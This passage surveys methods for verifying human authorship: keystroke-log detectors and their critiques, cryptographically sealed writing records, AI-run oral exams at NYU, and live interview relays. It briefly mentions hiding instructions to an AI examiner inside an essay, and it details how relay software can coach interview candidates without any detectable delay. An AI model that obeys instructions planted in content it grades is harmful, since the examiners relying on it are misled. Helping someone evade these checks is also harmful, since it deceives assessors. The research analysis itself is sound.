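An employer who confirms that the right applicant is on a call still doesn't know who composed the answers. For typed work, a verifier can try to find out by recording keystrokes. This record is process evidence, like the pointer traces that websites collect, but it covers the whole time spent writing. Of all the live tests, it bears most directly on human authorship. Transcription, in which a person types out what a machine or someone else composed, is much harder to spot than pasting, because the person presses every key instead of adding hundreds of characters at once.

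### What the record contains

A logging program records when the writer presses and releases each key. These times give the intervals between keys, typically a tenth to a fifth of a second in fluent typing, and the longer pauses between words and sentences. If the program also records the cursor's position, it can distinguish a correction to the last word from an insertion three paragraphs back.

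Researchers interpret these records using Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 theory of writing. In this theory, writers plan what to say, put it into words and revise it, moving back and forth between the three. Planning takes time, so pauses should be long where the content is hard, such as before a new idea. Revising leaves deletions and insertions in the record. Someone copying a text has nothing to plan and only typing errors to correct, so the text should grow steadily from start to finish.

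Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, tested this on argumentative essays. Before the release of ChatGPT, nearly 5,000 MTurk workers each wrote an essay within 30 minutes. The researchers picked 500 of the better ones, to match the quality of AI writing, and had other workers retype them. The table gives averages per essay.

| Measure | Composed | Retyped |
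|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (counting those over 0.2 s) | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
| Length of a pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Number of pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Share of typed text that survived | 82% | 95% |

The copyists paused more often inside words, probably because they could remember only a little of the source at a time.

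A classifier trained on 70% of the essays labeled 297 of the remaining 300 correctly. Crossley and colleagues describe two writers, presumed honest, whom it misclassified as copyists. One had made no insertions and the other only three. They may have planned carefully before typing, though the researchers could not rule out that they had used an early AI model.

The conditions favoured the classifier. The participants had no reason to disguise what they were doing, the copyists were told to reproduce the essay word for word, and the researchers rejected copies with several sentences missing.

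### Paraphrasing, harder questions and new writers

Students who use AI may reword its answers instead of copying them. In *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025) asked 69 Korean university students to answer three sets of six questions, in 100 to 120 words each. The questions ranged from naming historical figures to improving public spaces for people with disabilities. The students composed their own answers to one set, paraphrased ChatGPT's answers to another, and retyped its answers to the third word for word. The researchers trained classifiers on keystrokes from some students and tested them on keystrokes from others.

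The most accurate classifier relied on the timing of individual keys and pairs of keys. It recognised 95% of the composed answers, 83% of the paraphrased ones and 100% of the retyped ones. It misclassified most of the remaining paraphrased answers as composed. Eighteen Korean speakers who saw only the finished answers scored 69%, 42% and 49% respectively, where guessing would score 33%.

When the researchers trained classifiers of this kind on easier questions and tested them on harder ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 72%. Classifiers that used pauses, bursts of typing and revisions were 81 to 87% accurate under the same conditions. But in the main test, the most accurate of these misclassified 17% of the composed answers as paraphrased or retyped.

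Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, recorded the keystrokes of 40 students as they answered questions, first on their own and later with ChatGPT and the internet. A neural network wrongly flagged 28% of the unassisted work and missed 23% of the assisted work. When the researchers pooled this data with two older datasets and tested the network on people it had not trained on, it was only 64 to 67% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

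Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, got better results with a different kind of classifier. It used both typing data and features of the text, such as spelling mistakes and nouns per sentence. On recordings from 34 people who had retyped ChatGPT's answers, it flagged 12% of the honest work and missed 4% of the retyped work. With 90 other people who paraphrased ChatGPT's answers, it flagged 26% of the honest work and missed 16% of the paraphrased work.

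The same kind of classifier missed 95% of the AI-assisted work when the researchers trained it on the two older datasets, which contained no AI text. A school that bought a detector trained on other people's typing could therefore get much worse results than the vendor's tests suggest.

### A person retyping a machine's text

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, argues that all such detectors confuse two questions: whether a person pressed the keys, and whether that person composed the text. The January 2026 paper tests a detector based on how much the intervals between keys vary:

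δ = σ / μ,

where μ is the average interval and σ is its standard deviation. If the intervals average 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 200, δ is 1.

δ averaged 0.99 across 13,000 sessions of people typing and 0.15 for simulated software that presses a key every 30 to 80 milliseconds. A threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups perfectly. Condrey then applied this threshold to 34 sessions in which people retyped AI-written essays. All 34 passed as human, with an average δ of 0.99 and a minimum of 0.70. With a sample of 34, the true pass rate could be as low as 90%, but 845 retyping sessions from two other collections also passed.

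People who write with a model's help also pass. In 1,446 sessions where writers could accept suggestions from GPT-3, δ averaged 1.17 for those who accepted fewer than half and 1.25 for those who accepted more.

The result is correct, but it does not refute the studies above. Condrey set the threshold to tell people from programs, so any person at a keyboard should pass, whatever they are typing. The paper attributes this one-number test to Kundu and colleagues, but they trained a neural network on examples that included retyped text. The 34 sessions also come from the data that Mehta and colleagues used, and their classifier caught nearly all the retyped work in it. Condrey's test does establish that human rhythm alone is evidence of human presence and not of human authorship, so a product that checks only for human rhythm would pass anyone who copies a text by hand.

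### The non-identifiability argument

Condrey also argues that no better analysis of keystroke timing could solve the problem. The argument traces a chain of causes. Whether the text is composed or copied affects the typist's state of mind, which affects the movements of the fingers, which affect the timing. If one link breaks, the timing can carry no information about where the text came from. The proof makes three assumptions:

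1. The detector sees only the timing of the keystrokes.
2. For a given typist and sequence of characters, the timing has the same distribution whether the typist is composing or copying.
3. The copyist types the same sequence of characters that a genuine writer would have typed.

Write τ for the timing, *s* for the characters, *M* for the typist's way of moving and *f* for any calculation that a detector performs on the timing. The conclusion is that

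I(*f*(τ); provenance | *s*, *M*) = 0.

The left side is the mutual information, a measure of how much the detector's calculation reduces uncertainty about whether the typist composed the text, given the characters and the typist. By the second assumption, composing and copying produce the same timings equally often, so the timings contain no information about which took place, and no calculation can extract information that they don't contain.

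The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which Condrey's figures contradict. The paper reports the gap between composing and copying as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The gap is large when people copy fixed phrases (*d* = 1.28), but much smaller when they copy AI-written essays (*d* = 0.14).

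Condrey calls the second assumption idealised and replies that the gap is too small to use. If both groups are equally common and follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold is wrong with probability Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. That is 26% for *d* = 1.28 and 47% for *d* = 0.14.

These error rates are for a detector that uses only δ. Combining *k* independent measures with the same *d* is equivalent to using a single measure with *d*√*k*. Four such measures at 1.28 would be equivalent to one at 2.56, which lowers the error from 26% to 10%. Real measures are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but Crossley and colleagues used 65 of them and were wrong 1% of the time. Once the second assumption fails, the proof no longer limits how accurate a detector can be.

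The third assumption is also stronger than it looks, because a copyist who typed the same sequence of keystrokes as a genuine writer would have to reproduce the writer's false starts and deleted sentences. Lack of revision was one of the main signs that identified the copyists Crossley and colleagues recorded.

A narrower version of the argument still holds, which is that the more closely a copyist behaves like a writer, the harder it is to tell them apart from the record. Paraphrasing already makes copying look more like writing, because someone who rewords an answer has to do some of the planning and revising that a detector looks for. None of these studies gave people a reason to fool the detector, so detection rates could be much lower for cheats who know they are being recorded.

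### Comparing the pauses with the content

Condrey has also proposed a way around the attack. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, argues that a verifier should check whether the pauses come in the right places. The method scores each word for difficulty, for instance by how unexpected it is after the two words before it, and compares the score with the pause that precedes the word. The resulting Cognitive Load Correlation is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the two quantities. Without ties, it is

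ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of words and *d*ᵢ is the difference between a word's rank for difficulty and its rank for pause length.

Suppose five words are ordered from easiest to hardest. If a writer's pauses before them rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. If a copyist's pauses rank 4, 1, 3, 5 and 2, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0. The copyist also pauses, but the lengths of those pauses don't correlate with how hard the words were to think of.

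Condrey reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for transcribing. The gap is large, but the two ranges come from different datasets. The composers wrote essays and academic papers, while most of the copyists typed short phrases, so some of the gap may come from the task or the people. Condrey leaves testing the same people on both composing and transcribing to future work.

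The paper's main test used essays by 4,971 writers, and its classifier separated genuine sessions from attacks with an AUC of 0.83. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with the same error rate for genuine sessions and attacks would reject about one honest writer in four. More importantly, the attacks consisted of pasted text and three kinds of artificial timing, and none involved a person retyping a text. The classifier also used only a proxy for the correlation, alongside six other measures. The two most important measures were the irregularity of the intervals and how closely each interval resembled the one before. The AUC is therefore little evidence that comparing timing with content would catch people retyping a text.

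The idea is still plausible, since it tests for the pauses that the theory of writing predicts. But copyists may also slow down at difficult words. Condrey notes that people transcribing in a second language might do so, which would make them look as if they were composing. Condrey concedes that a determined cheat could rehearse a convincing performance, but estimates that rehearsing would take about as long as writing the text.

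Condrey, the sole author of both papers, works for Writerslogic, which develops software for recording the writing process. The attack undermines products that rely on timing alone, and the reply supports the kind of product the company is building. Both papers may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason for someone else to run the missing experiment.

### How many honest writers a detector would accuse

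Suppose 1,000 students submit essays and 100 of them transcribed theirs. A threshold that rejects one honest writer in six would lead to accusations against 150 of the 900 honest students. Even if it also caught all 100 who transcribed, 150 of the 250 accusations would be false.

The figure of one in six comes from Condrey's attack paper, where raising the threshold for δ to 0.80 rejects 16.3% of honest sessions. The higher threshold was meant to stop software that fakes human timing, and it would hardly affect people who retype. Their δ averaged 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so about 94% of them would still pass if it follows a bell curve. The threshold would flag six copyists and 147 honest students.

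The table applies each study's error rates to the same 1,000 essays. Crossley and colleagues report one misjudged honest essay out of 150 in one part of their paper and two in another, so their row shows a range.

| Detector | Honest students accused (of 900) | Copyists caught (of 100) | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six rejected, every copyist caught | 150 | 100 | 40% |
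| Condrey's δ threshold of 0.80 | 147 | 6 | 4% |
| Kundu and colleagues (any AI help) | 254 | 77 | 23% |
| Mehta and colleagues (retyped text) | 110 | 96 | 47% |
| Roh and colleagues (key timing) | 43 | 100 | 70% |
| Crossley and colleagues | 6–12 | 99 | about 90% |

The share of correct accusations also depends on how common cheating is. If only 10 of the 1,000 students had transcribed their essays, even the error rates from Crossley and colleagues would produce about one false accusation for every correct one.

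Correctly detecting retyping may still lead to a false accusation, because people also retype their own work, as when a student drafts an essay by hand and then types it up. In one of the older datasets that Kundu and colleagues used to represent assisted writing, people retyped texts they had composed themselves, so a detector trained on this data learns to flag human authors.

Rajesh Kumar of Bucknell University, who co-wrote three of the studies in the table, does not think the method is ready to decide cases by itself. In his view, it first needs testing outside controlled experiments (Ferlazzo, 2026, *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*). Until then, a flag can at most justify asking the student about the essay.

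### Sealed records

A detector is also useless if students can edit the log before handing it in. Condrey (2026), in *Proof of Process*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet, proposes sealing the record as the person writes. At regular checkpoints, software on the writer's computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anything in the input changes. In simplified form,

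*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, documentᵢ, timingᵢ),

where H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash from the previous checkpoint. Because each hash depends on the one before, altering an early checkpoint would invalidate every later one. The software also runs a long calculation whose steps it cannot do in parallel, which prevents anyone from producing an hour's record in a minute.

The seal proves that the checkpoints happened in order, that at least a certain amount of time passed, and that nobody has since changed the record. The draft explicitly excludes conclusions about whether a human or an AI produced the content, whether the writer cheated, and who the writer is. But Condrey claims in the abstract that a verifier can "cryptographically distinguish" human keystrokes from algorithmic generation. The cryptography cannot do that. A student who spends an hour retyping a chatbot's essay will get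 a valid record of an hour's typing. The software also runs on the student's own computer, so the seal can't guarantee that the input was genuine when the software recorded it.

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and submitting one does not make it a standard. *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), a companion draft on the format of the evidence, expired in August 2026 while still an individual submission. By then, Condrey had continued the proposal under a new name in *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* (Condrey, 2026).

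*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) describes a way to hide the keystrokes from the verifier. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The writer's computer produces a proof every 30 seconds. Each proof shows that 12 measures of typing lie within three standard deviations of the human average, that the times are in order and that the chain of hashes is intact. The verifier learns only whether the proof is valid. A laptop takes about 23 seconds to generate the proofs for an hour of writing.

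Despite the title, these checks do not prove human authorship. Condrey acknowledges that a person retyping AI text will usually pass the timing checks, "because the typist is, in fact, human". To catch copyists, the design adds a test of how much the writer revised. This test falls partly outside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier must see some statistics about the edits. Condrey estimates that the test would reject 4.1% of genuine writers and accept 6.3% of copyists. The estimate relies on a dataset that Condrey describes as covering 143 students in this paper but 10 in the paper on timing and content. None of the datasets included real AI-assisted writing, so Condrey simulated the cheating.

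Condrey also calculates that a forger's chance of passing every check in an hour is below 1 in 10¹¹⁸. The calculation multiplies the chances of passing at each checkpoint, which assumes that the results are independent. But someone retyping a text passes each checkpoint for the same reason, so repeating the checks adds almost no evidence. If the results were independent, nearly all honest writers would fail too. An hour contains 120 checkpoints with 12 measures each, or 1,440 checks, and a writer with a 99.7% chance of passing each one would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Neither figure is realistic, because a person's typing changes little from one half-minute to the next.

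### Writing replays and privacy

Teachers can also watch the writing process themselves with writing-replay products, which use the log to play back a document as it was written. The keystrokes must be logged during writing because, as Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, nobody can reconstruct them from a finished essay. The paper introduces Cursive, a commercial tool that collects these logs in classrooms. Thibault works for the company that makes it.

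A replay gives the teacher something more concrete to discuss than a score. It may show a student abandoning an argument halfway through or moving a paragraph. But it shows only how the text entered the document, so a student who gets each idea from a chatbot on a phone and rewords it while typing may appear to be writing normally. The human judges in the Korean experiment saw only finished answers, so we can't infer from their poor results how well teachers would do with replays.

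Recording keystrokes may discourage some cheating even when detection is unreliable. Roh and colleagues cite a study of a programming course that required students to submit keystroke logs. The students reported less temptation to plagiarise, and the rate of plagiarism fell slightly. Most viewed the system positively, though some said it made them anxious or worried about privacy.

Keystroke logs raise privacy concerns because they can reveal much more than who wrote a text. Condrey cites research linking typing patterns to early Parkinson's disease, and research using them to recognise emotional states with 77 to 88% accuracy and to identify individuals across documents. Condrey also classes typing patterns as sensitive biometric data under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. A replay of the log also shows every sentence the writer deleted.

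The risk of a false accusation may be higher for people who type unusually. Condrey lists two-finger typists, children, people writing in a second language, people with motor impairments and people who use screen readers, and acknowledges having no test results for many of these groups. Someone who dictates leaves no keystrokes while composing. But Condrey also cites one study of large-scale writing assessments in which keystroke detectors showed negligible differences in fairness between demographic groups.

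Condrey recommends that recording be opt-in, that refusing not affect students' grades, and that schools delete the raw timing data once they have made a decision. These conditions are reasonable, but they limit enforcement because a student who plans to cheat can decline the recording and take the alternative, for which Condrey suggests an oral defence of the work.

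## Oral examinations and live interviews

In an oral defence, the examiner asks the student to explain the finished work and infers that a student who can explain it probably wrote it. This method requires no record of the writing process.

Inferring authorship from an oral exam can fail in both directions. Brownlie's *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* describes one student who uses AI to rehearse convincing answers and passes, and another who wrote every word but freezes under pressure.

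Suppose 80 students in a class of 100 wrote their own essays, and nine in ten of them can explain their work in an oral exam. The other 20 used a machine, and four in ten of them have studied its text well enough to explain it. Then 80 students pass, including eight who didn't write their essays, and eight of the 20 who fail wrote their own. A bad performance is therefore poor grounds for an accusation, even when the exam separates the two groups fairly well.

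### An AI examiner at New York University

Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos taught a course on managing AI products at NYU's business school. The written assignments looked "suspiciously good", according to The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams*, so the two began questioning students in class without warning. Many could not explain a single decision in their own work.

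Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe the final exam they built in response. Students logged in from home at any time over nine days and recorded themselves on a webcam. One AI agent checked their identity, a second asked about their project, and a third discussed a business case from the course. Each agent made up its questions during the exam.

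| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Scores on which all three AI graders agreed, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| Same, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Examiner's turns that contained several questions | 31% | 11% |
| Students who said it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

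Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 graded the transcripts. Each model gave 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities, such as how well the student framed the problem, and supported its scores with quotes from the transcript. It then read the other two models' scores and reasons and could revise its own. Finally, Claude combined everything into a mark out of 20.

In the first term, Gemini's initial scores averaged 16.3 and Claude's 13.0. Discussion narrowed the gap, but the models had just read one another's scores, so they might have converged even if the marks were wrong. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cannot rule this out, though they note that the models cited specific passages when they changed a score.

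The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 of the first exams. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, which were the most lenient, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them. Blind marking would have been a better check. For the second term, the researchers made a rule to send disputed exams to a human, and it flagged one of 37 exams.

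These results concern only whether the marks were consistent. None of the five qualities was about who did the project, and nobody knew which students had relied on AI, so the trial gives no error rate for authorship. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that students cannot improvise consistent answers about decisions in work they did not do. The trial did not test this claim, though it is plausible for an unprepared student. Fortune (2026) reports that students did the project in groups, so some could presumably explain a teammate's choices.

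The results show one innocent reason for a poor explanation. In the first term, 27% of students scored 0 or 1 out of 4 on designing experiments, which the course had covered too briefly. After the instructors gave it more time, nobody in the next class scored below 2. An examiner checking for cheating could have mistaken the first class's low scores for evidence that students had not done their own work.

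Ipeirotis and Rizakos respond to the concern about students rehearsing by arguing that anyone who can answer arbitrary follow-up questions has learned the material. This is a good defence of the exam as a test of understanding, which is what most courses want to certify. In making it, they also concede that passing doesn't establish authorship.

### What went wrong

The AI examiner often asked several questions at once, and over half of the suggestions in the first exit survey mentioned this. Telling the model to stop helped only a little. In the second term, a separate program checked each turn and made the model limit it to one question, which reduced the problem by about two-thirds.

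When students asked the examiner to repeat a question, it tended to reword the question, sometimes changing its meaning. It also treated five seconds of silence as a dropped connection and interrupted students with "Are you there?" while they were thinking. The researchers raised the limit to 15 seconds, but students still complained, and the next version will wait 30. The first class also disliked the examiner's voice, which was cloned from a professor's conference speech, and one student suggested making it "less mean."

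The examiner's most serious fault, for a live test, was that it did not choose cases at random. Its instructions were to pick randomly from eight business cases, but it picked the same one, about the property company Zillow, in six of the first seven exams. After the researchers removed that case, it picked one on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. Under random selection, a student who had prepared only the Zillow case would have a one-in-eight chance of getting it, but in that first week the chance was closer to six in seven. In the second term, ordinary code chose the case, and no case came up in more than eight of the 37 exams.

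### What the exam cost

The Decoder reported that the first exam cost $15 for 36 students, or 42 cents each. Washington Square News (2026), NYU's student newspaper, put it at about 45 cents each. The later paper reports grading costs of 29 cents per student in the first term and 96 cents in the second, when a more expensive model combined the scores. Neither figure includes the voice service, a $99 monthly subscription. One month's fee divided among 36 students adds $2.75 each.

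For a class too large for the subscription, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate a cost of about $3.40 per 30-minute exam. Two human examiners paid $25 an hour each would cost $25 for the same half-hour. The AI therefore costs about a seventh as much as the human examiners, compared with a fiftieth or less at 42 cents. Writing the questions and marking scheme took another four to eight hours of staff time.

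### Asking an AI who wrote the essay

Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built an AI examiner meant to judge authorship. It reads the student's essay, asks four or five typed questions about it, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the student wrote it. A human examiner then reads the transcript and decides.

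Their demonstration used an essay on debt forgiveness in the Gospels that one of them, Lyndon Drake, had written as an Oxford undergraduate in 2012. Drake answered the questions well and added a parallel that the essay had missed. The program gave a score of 95. This shows that it can recognise a fluent author, but the demonstration didn't include a fluent non-author for comparison. Another scholar of the Gospels might have scored just as high after studying the essay for an hour.

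Church and colleagues acknowledge that an easier way to cheat is to paste the examiner's questions into a language model and paste back its replies. A student could also hide instructions to the AI examiner in the essay itself. They conclude that students would have to take the test on secure computers in a supervised room.

### How evenly examiners question

Human examiners have trouble giving every candidate the same test. Brownlie describes a study of oral exams in Norwegian secondary schools in which the students' opening presentations lasted 5 to 16 minutes and the discussions that followed lasted 7 to 23 minutes. A follow-up study found that the same examiners asked some students fewer than 10 questions and others nearly 50.

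Marte Søve Syverud's doctoral thesis, summarised in the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public Defence* (2024), likewise found that the number of questions varied within and between pairs of examiners. Some students also faced questions on a narrower part of the subject than others.

Oral exams are much better at catching people who did not write their own work when they include more questions. Suppose an author has a 97% chance of answering any one question well, a non-author has an 80% chance, and the examiner passes anyone who stumbles on at most 10% of the questions. In a ten-question exam, 97% of authors and 38% of non-authors would pass. With 50 questions, over 99% of authors would pass but only 5% of non-authors. The calculation treats each question as independent, which exaggerates the benefit of asking more, since a well-prepared cheat will do well on most of them, but ten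 questions are still a much weaker test than 50.

Differences in exam length may do less harm in ordinary grading. In NYU's first term, the student with the shortest exam scored 19 out of 20 in nine minutes, while the student with the longest scored 12 in 41 minutes. A good examiner may need less time to recognise a strong student.

Norwegian exams have two examiners, but they agree on a grade by discussing it, so the second opinion is not independent. Syverud found that the student's own teacher tends to act as an advocate and the visiting examiner as a judge. Solem, Landmark and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment in practice*, filmed 29 of these discussions to study how examiners reach agreement, particularly when they initially disagree.

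Human examiners also ask several questions at once, but this does not always hurt the candidate. *Asking more than one question in one turn in oral examinations* (2021), another study of filmed Norwegian exams, found that grouping questions in one turn helped candidates build their answers. A rule like NYU's, which allows only one question per turn, may therefore remove some of this help as well as the confusion.

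Universities have tried several ways of examining large classes. Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe two earlier projects with 600 students each. In one, students recorded video answers, so nobody could ask follow-up questions. In the other, a language model led the questioning and students could speak or type. People graded the students in both. According to Times Higher Education, more than 30 universities have used "interactive orals", unscripted conversations set in a professional situation such as a meeting with a client.

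### Papers that their authors must explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now makes a similar demand of researchers. Every submission to its 2027 edition must include a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names.

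The video is meant as evidence that at least one author understands the paper, not as proof of human authorship, since the committee allows authors to use AI. Checking a proof is a separate task that software can help with. For the 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional review by an AI tool optimised for checking mathematical rigour. Only the authors and the trial's organisers could see the review.

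A recorded video is not a live test. The author knows the task in advance, can read from a script written by a model, and can re-record after every mistake. Nobody can interrupt to ask why a lemma needs its assumption. The requirement does take each author some time and makes them claim on camera to understand the paper, which may discourage people from submitting work they cannot discuss. Submissions still rose. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

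Hiring committees can question candidates directly. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) discusses a proposal by a group of theory faculty, who urge committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. With at most three recent works to discuss, a committee has time to ask follow-up questions, which a video doesn't allow.

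### Feeding answers to a candidate

Many job interviews take place by video, where a candidate can get help while speaking. Interview-assistance software processes the call's audio and gives the candidate suggested answers to repeat, as text or speech. Companies that sell monitoring tools publish estimates of how many candidates cheat, but these are weak evidence because the companies profit from employers' concern.

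In this relay, the candidate waits for the software's first useful words. The table allows 0.4 seconds for the candidate to take them in and start speaking, which is realistic for someone who has practised.

| System | First words after | Candidate starts after |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate programs, as in ChatGPT's first voice mode | 5 s | 5.4 s |
| A slower voice model of 2026 | 1.2 s | 1.6 s |
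| A fast full-duplex model | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |

An honest candidate needs well over a second to compose a sentence in reply to an unexpected question, so the faster systems cause no suspicious pause. The delay also occurs only once per answer, because people speak about two and a half words a second and a model can easily generate text faster than that.

Even software that drafts answers slowly is hard to catch if the candidate stalls. Repeating a seven-word question takes almost three seconds and looks like careful listening. A long question also helps a cheating candidate, because the software can start drafting an answer before the interviewer finishes.

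Interviewers can lengthen the delay with short follow-ups and interruptions. If they ask "Why?" in the middle of an answer, the software can't start generating a reply before the question ends, and the text already on the screen doesn't answer it. Pointing to part of a drawing also adds delay if the software has no view of the drawing, because the candidate must first describe what the interviewer means. Glasses with a camera would remove that step.

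A difficult calculation is less useful because it also slows honest candidates. Ipeirotis and Rizakos want future AI examiners to ask about particular slides or lines of code in a student's project. Such questions would expose someone who had never read the work, but a helper with a copy of the file could answer them quickly.

The interviewer can also ask how the work came about, for example which approach the candidate tried first and abandoned. A model without that information can only invent an answer. It may do so without a suspicious delay, but the interviewer can compare the answer with earlier drafts or return to it 20 minutes later.

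Faster models shorten the wait for the first words, while the candidate's 0.4 seconds stays about the same. Once the total delay falls below an honest person's thinking time, asking quicker questions no longer helps. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that live coaching is "not fully preventable" in an exam taken at home. They think a fluent student who repeated the answers naturally could not be detected from the transcript or the video.

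### What the interviewer notices

Speech shadowing is the closest laboratory version of this kind of cheating. In *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, Corti and Gillespie call a person who shadows a chatbot an "echoborg".

In one experiment from a 2015 paper, Corti and Gillespie had interrogators take part in a Turing test either through a text screen or face to face with an echoborg, a person who speaks a chatbot's words aloud. The human speaker made the chatbot seem more human-like but did not improve its chance of passing. The interrogators were listening for a machine, and the chatbot's answers were strange enough to give it away. Current models rarely make that kind of mistake, so an interviewer who listens for odd answers has much less evidence.

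Interviewers who don't suspect that a speaker's answers come from software may even help the software. Corti and Gillespie (2016) studied "repairs", or attempts to clear up a misunderstanding. People made the most repairs when they talked in person with someone they believed was speaking for themselves, and fewer when they communicated through a screen or knew that a machine had chosen the words. An unsuspecting interviewer may therefore treat a strange answer as a misunderstanding and rephrase the question, which gives the software a second chance to answer.

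### What a supervised room adds

Some teachers and employers have returned to in-person questioning. Clay Shirky, who oversees AI in education at NYU, told Fortune that instructors feel a need to look students in the eye. Meeting in person rules out a face swap and makes it harder to send a substitute, but it doesn't stop someone from repeating answers heard through an earpiece, as the echoborg did face to face with its listeners.

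A supervised room lets the examiner control how outside help could reach the candidate. Staff can check identity at the door, collect phones and glasses, look for earpieces, and provide a computer without internet access. An invigilator can also see parts of the room that a webcam misses. At NYU, the webcam recording was meant to discourage a second person from whispering or typing answers, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that a helper could still use a screen outside the camera's view.

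These checks depend on the search, which may miss a small enough earpiece. If they work, a pass shows that the candidate could explain the work without help at that moment. They don't cover what happened beforehand, so a candidate who spent a week learning to defend a machine's essay could still pass. Establishing authorship would require the candidate to write in the room as well, which suits a short essay but not a project that takes a whole term.

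### Anxiety, disability, language and cost

Live questioning favours people who speak quickly and stay calm. Brownlie cites a German study in which university students felt more anxious in oral exams than in written ones, and recommends regular practice. Practice may help, but all nine NYU respondents who had taken an oral exam before found the AI version more stressful than a written exam. Nine people are too few to settle whether practice helps. Some students with accommodations for anxiety said the AI examiner was less stressful than their usual exams.

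Students working in a second language may know an answer but struggle to express it under pressure, as one international student at NYU reported. The researchers added a live transcript so that students could see when the software had misheard them, which helps with accents but not with finding the words. A stutter or slow processing speed can cause the same difficulty for a student who understands the material.

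Extra time to think helps slow speakers, but it makes cheating easier in a remote exam. NYU now plans to allow students 30 seconds of silence, and a relayed answer takes only a second or two. Letting students who cannot speak easily type their answers creates the same problem, because they could paste in text. In a supervised room, an examiner can offer both accommodations without giving a helper a chance to supply answers. Fairness to slow speakers is therefore one of the better arguments for holding oral exams in person.

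A supervised room also costs money, and it removes much of the appeal of NYU's exam, which students could take at home whenever they liked. Church and colleagues point out that software can question a whole class at once, so a few invigilators could supervise many students. This works for typed exams, but students who speak their answers would need separate rooms.

Human examiners may be practical in smaller classes. The University of Twente's *Oral Exams* says an oral exam may take less staff time in total than setting and grading open written questions, and suggests considering one for up to about 100 students. It warns that the work is tiring and that there is time for only a few questions.

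Brownlie proposes a shorter format in which students hand in an annotated draft and then talk with the teacher for five minutes about one source they chose, one revision they made and how they used AI. For 200 students, the conversations would take about 17 hours. Five minutes is too short to expose a well-prepared cheat, but the teacher can compare the student's answers with the draft.

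## Drawing and playing music live

People watching a painter or musician see the work take shape, which gives them an advantage over an examiner who hears an explanation afterwards. What they learn about authorship depends on how much of the work the artist makes in front of them.

The performance scholar Philip Auslander (2012), in *Digital liveness*, points out that nobody needed to call a performance "live" until there were recordings to contrast it with. The word came into use decades after recording began, when radio made the distinction harder to hear. People who played a gramophone record knew they weren't at a concert, but radio listeners couldn't see where the sound came from, so they couldn't tell whether it was recorded. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of "live" in this sense comes from a BBC yearbook for 1934, which mentions complaints about too much recorded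 material.

A live performance normally puts performers and audience in the same place at the same time. A live broadcast keeps only the shared time, and a video of an artist at work keeps neither. Auslander once thought that technology feels live because it responds in real time. He later argued that the audience must also accept it as live, as people do with a chatbot's replies but not with the letters that appear as they type. His account describes what audiences experience, and a good fake can produce the same experience. A verifier, however, needs to know whether someone is making the sound or picture now.

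Long before AI, appearing live on stage was unreliable proof that a pop singer had sung the music. The duo Milli Vanilli won the Grammy for Best New Artist of 1989, then lost it when their producer admitted that they had mimed at concerts and hadn't sung on the record either. Both men danced live on stage, but the voices belonged to other people. Miming to one's own recording is a milder case, since the singer did sing the song, only earlier. A backing track plays recorded parts alongside the musicians, and the audience may not know which sounds are live.

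### Layers and time-lapses

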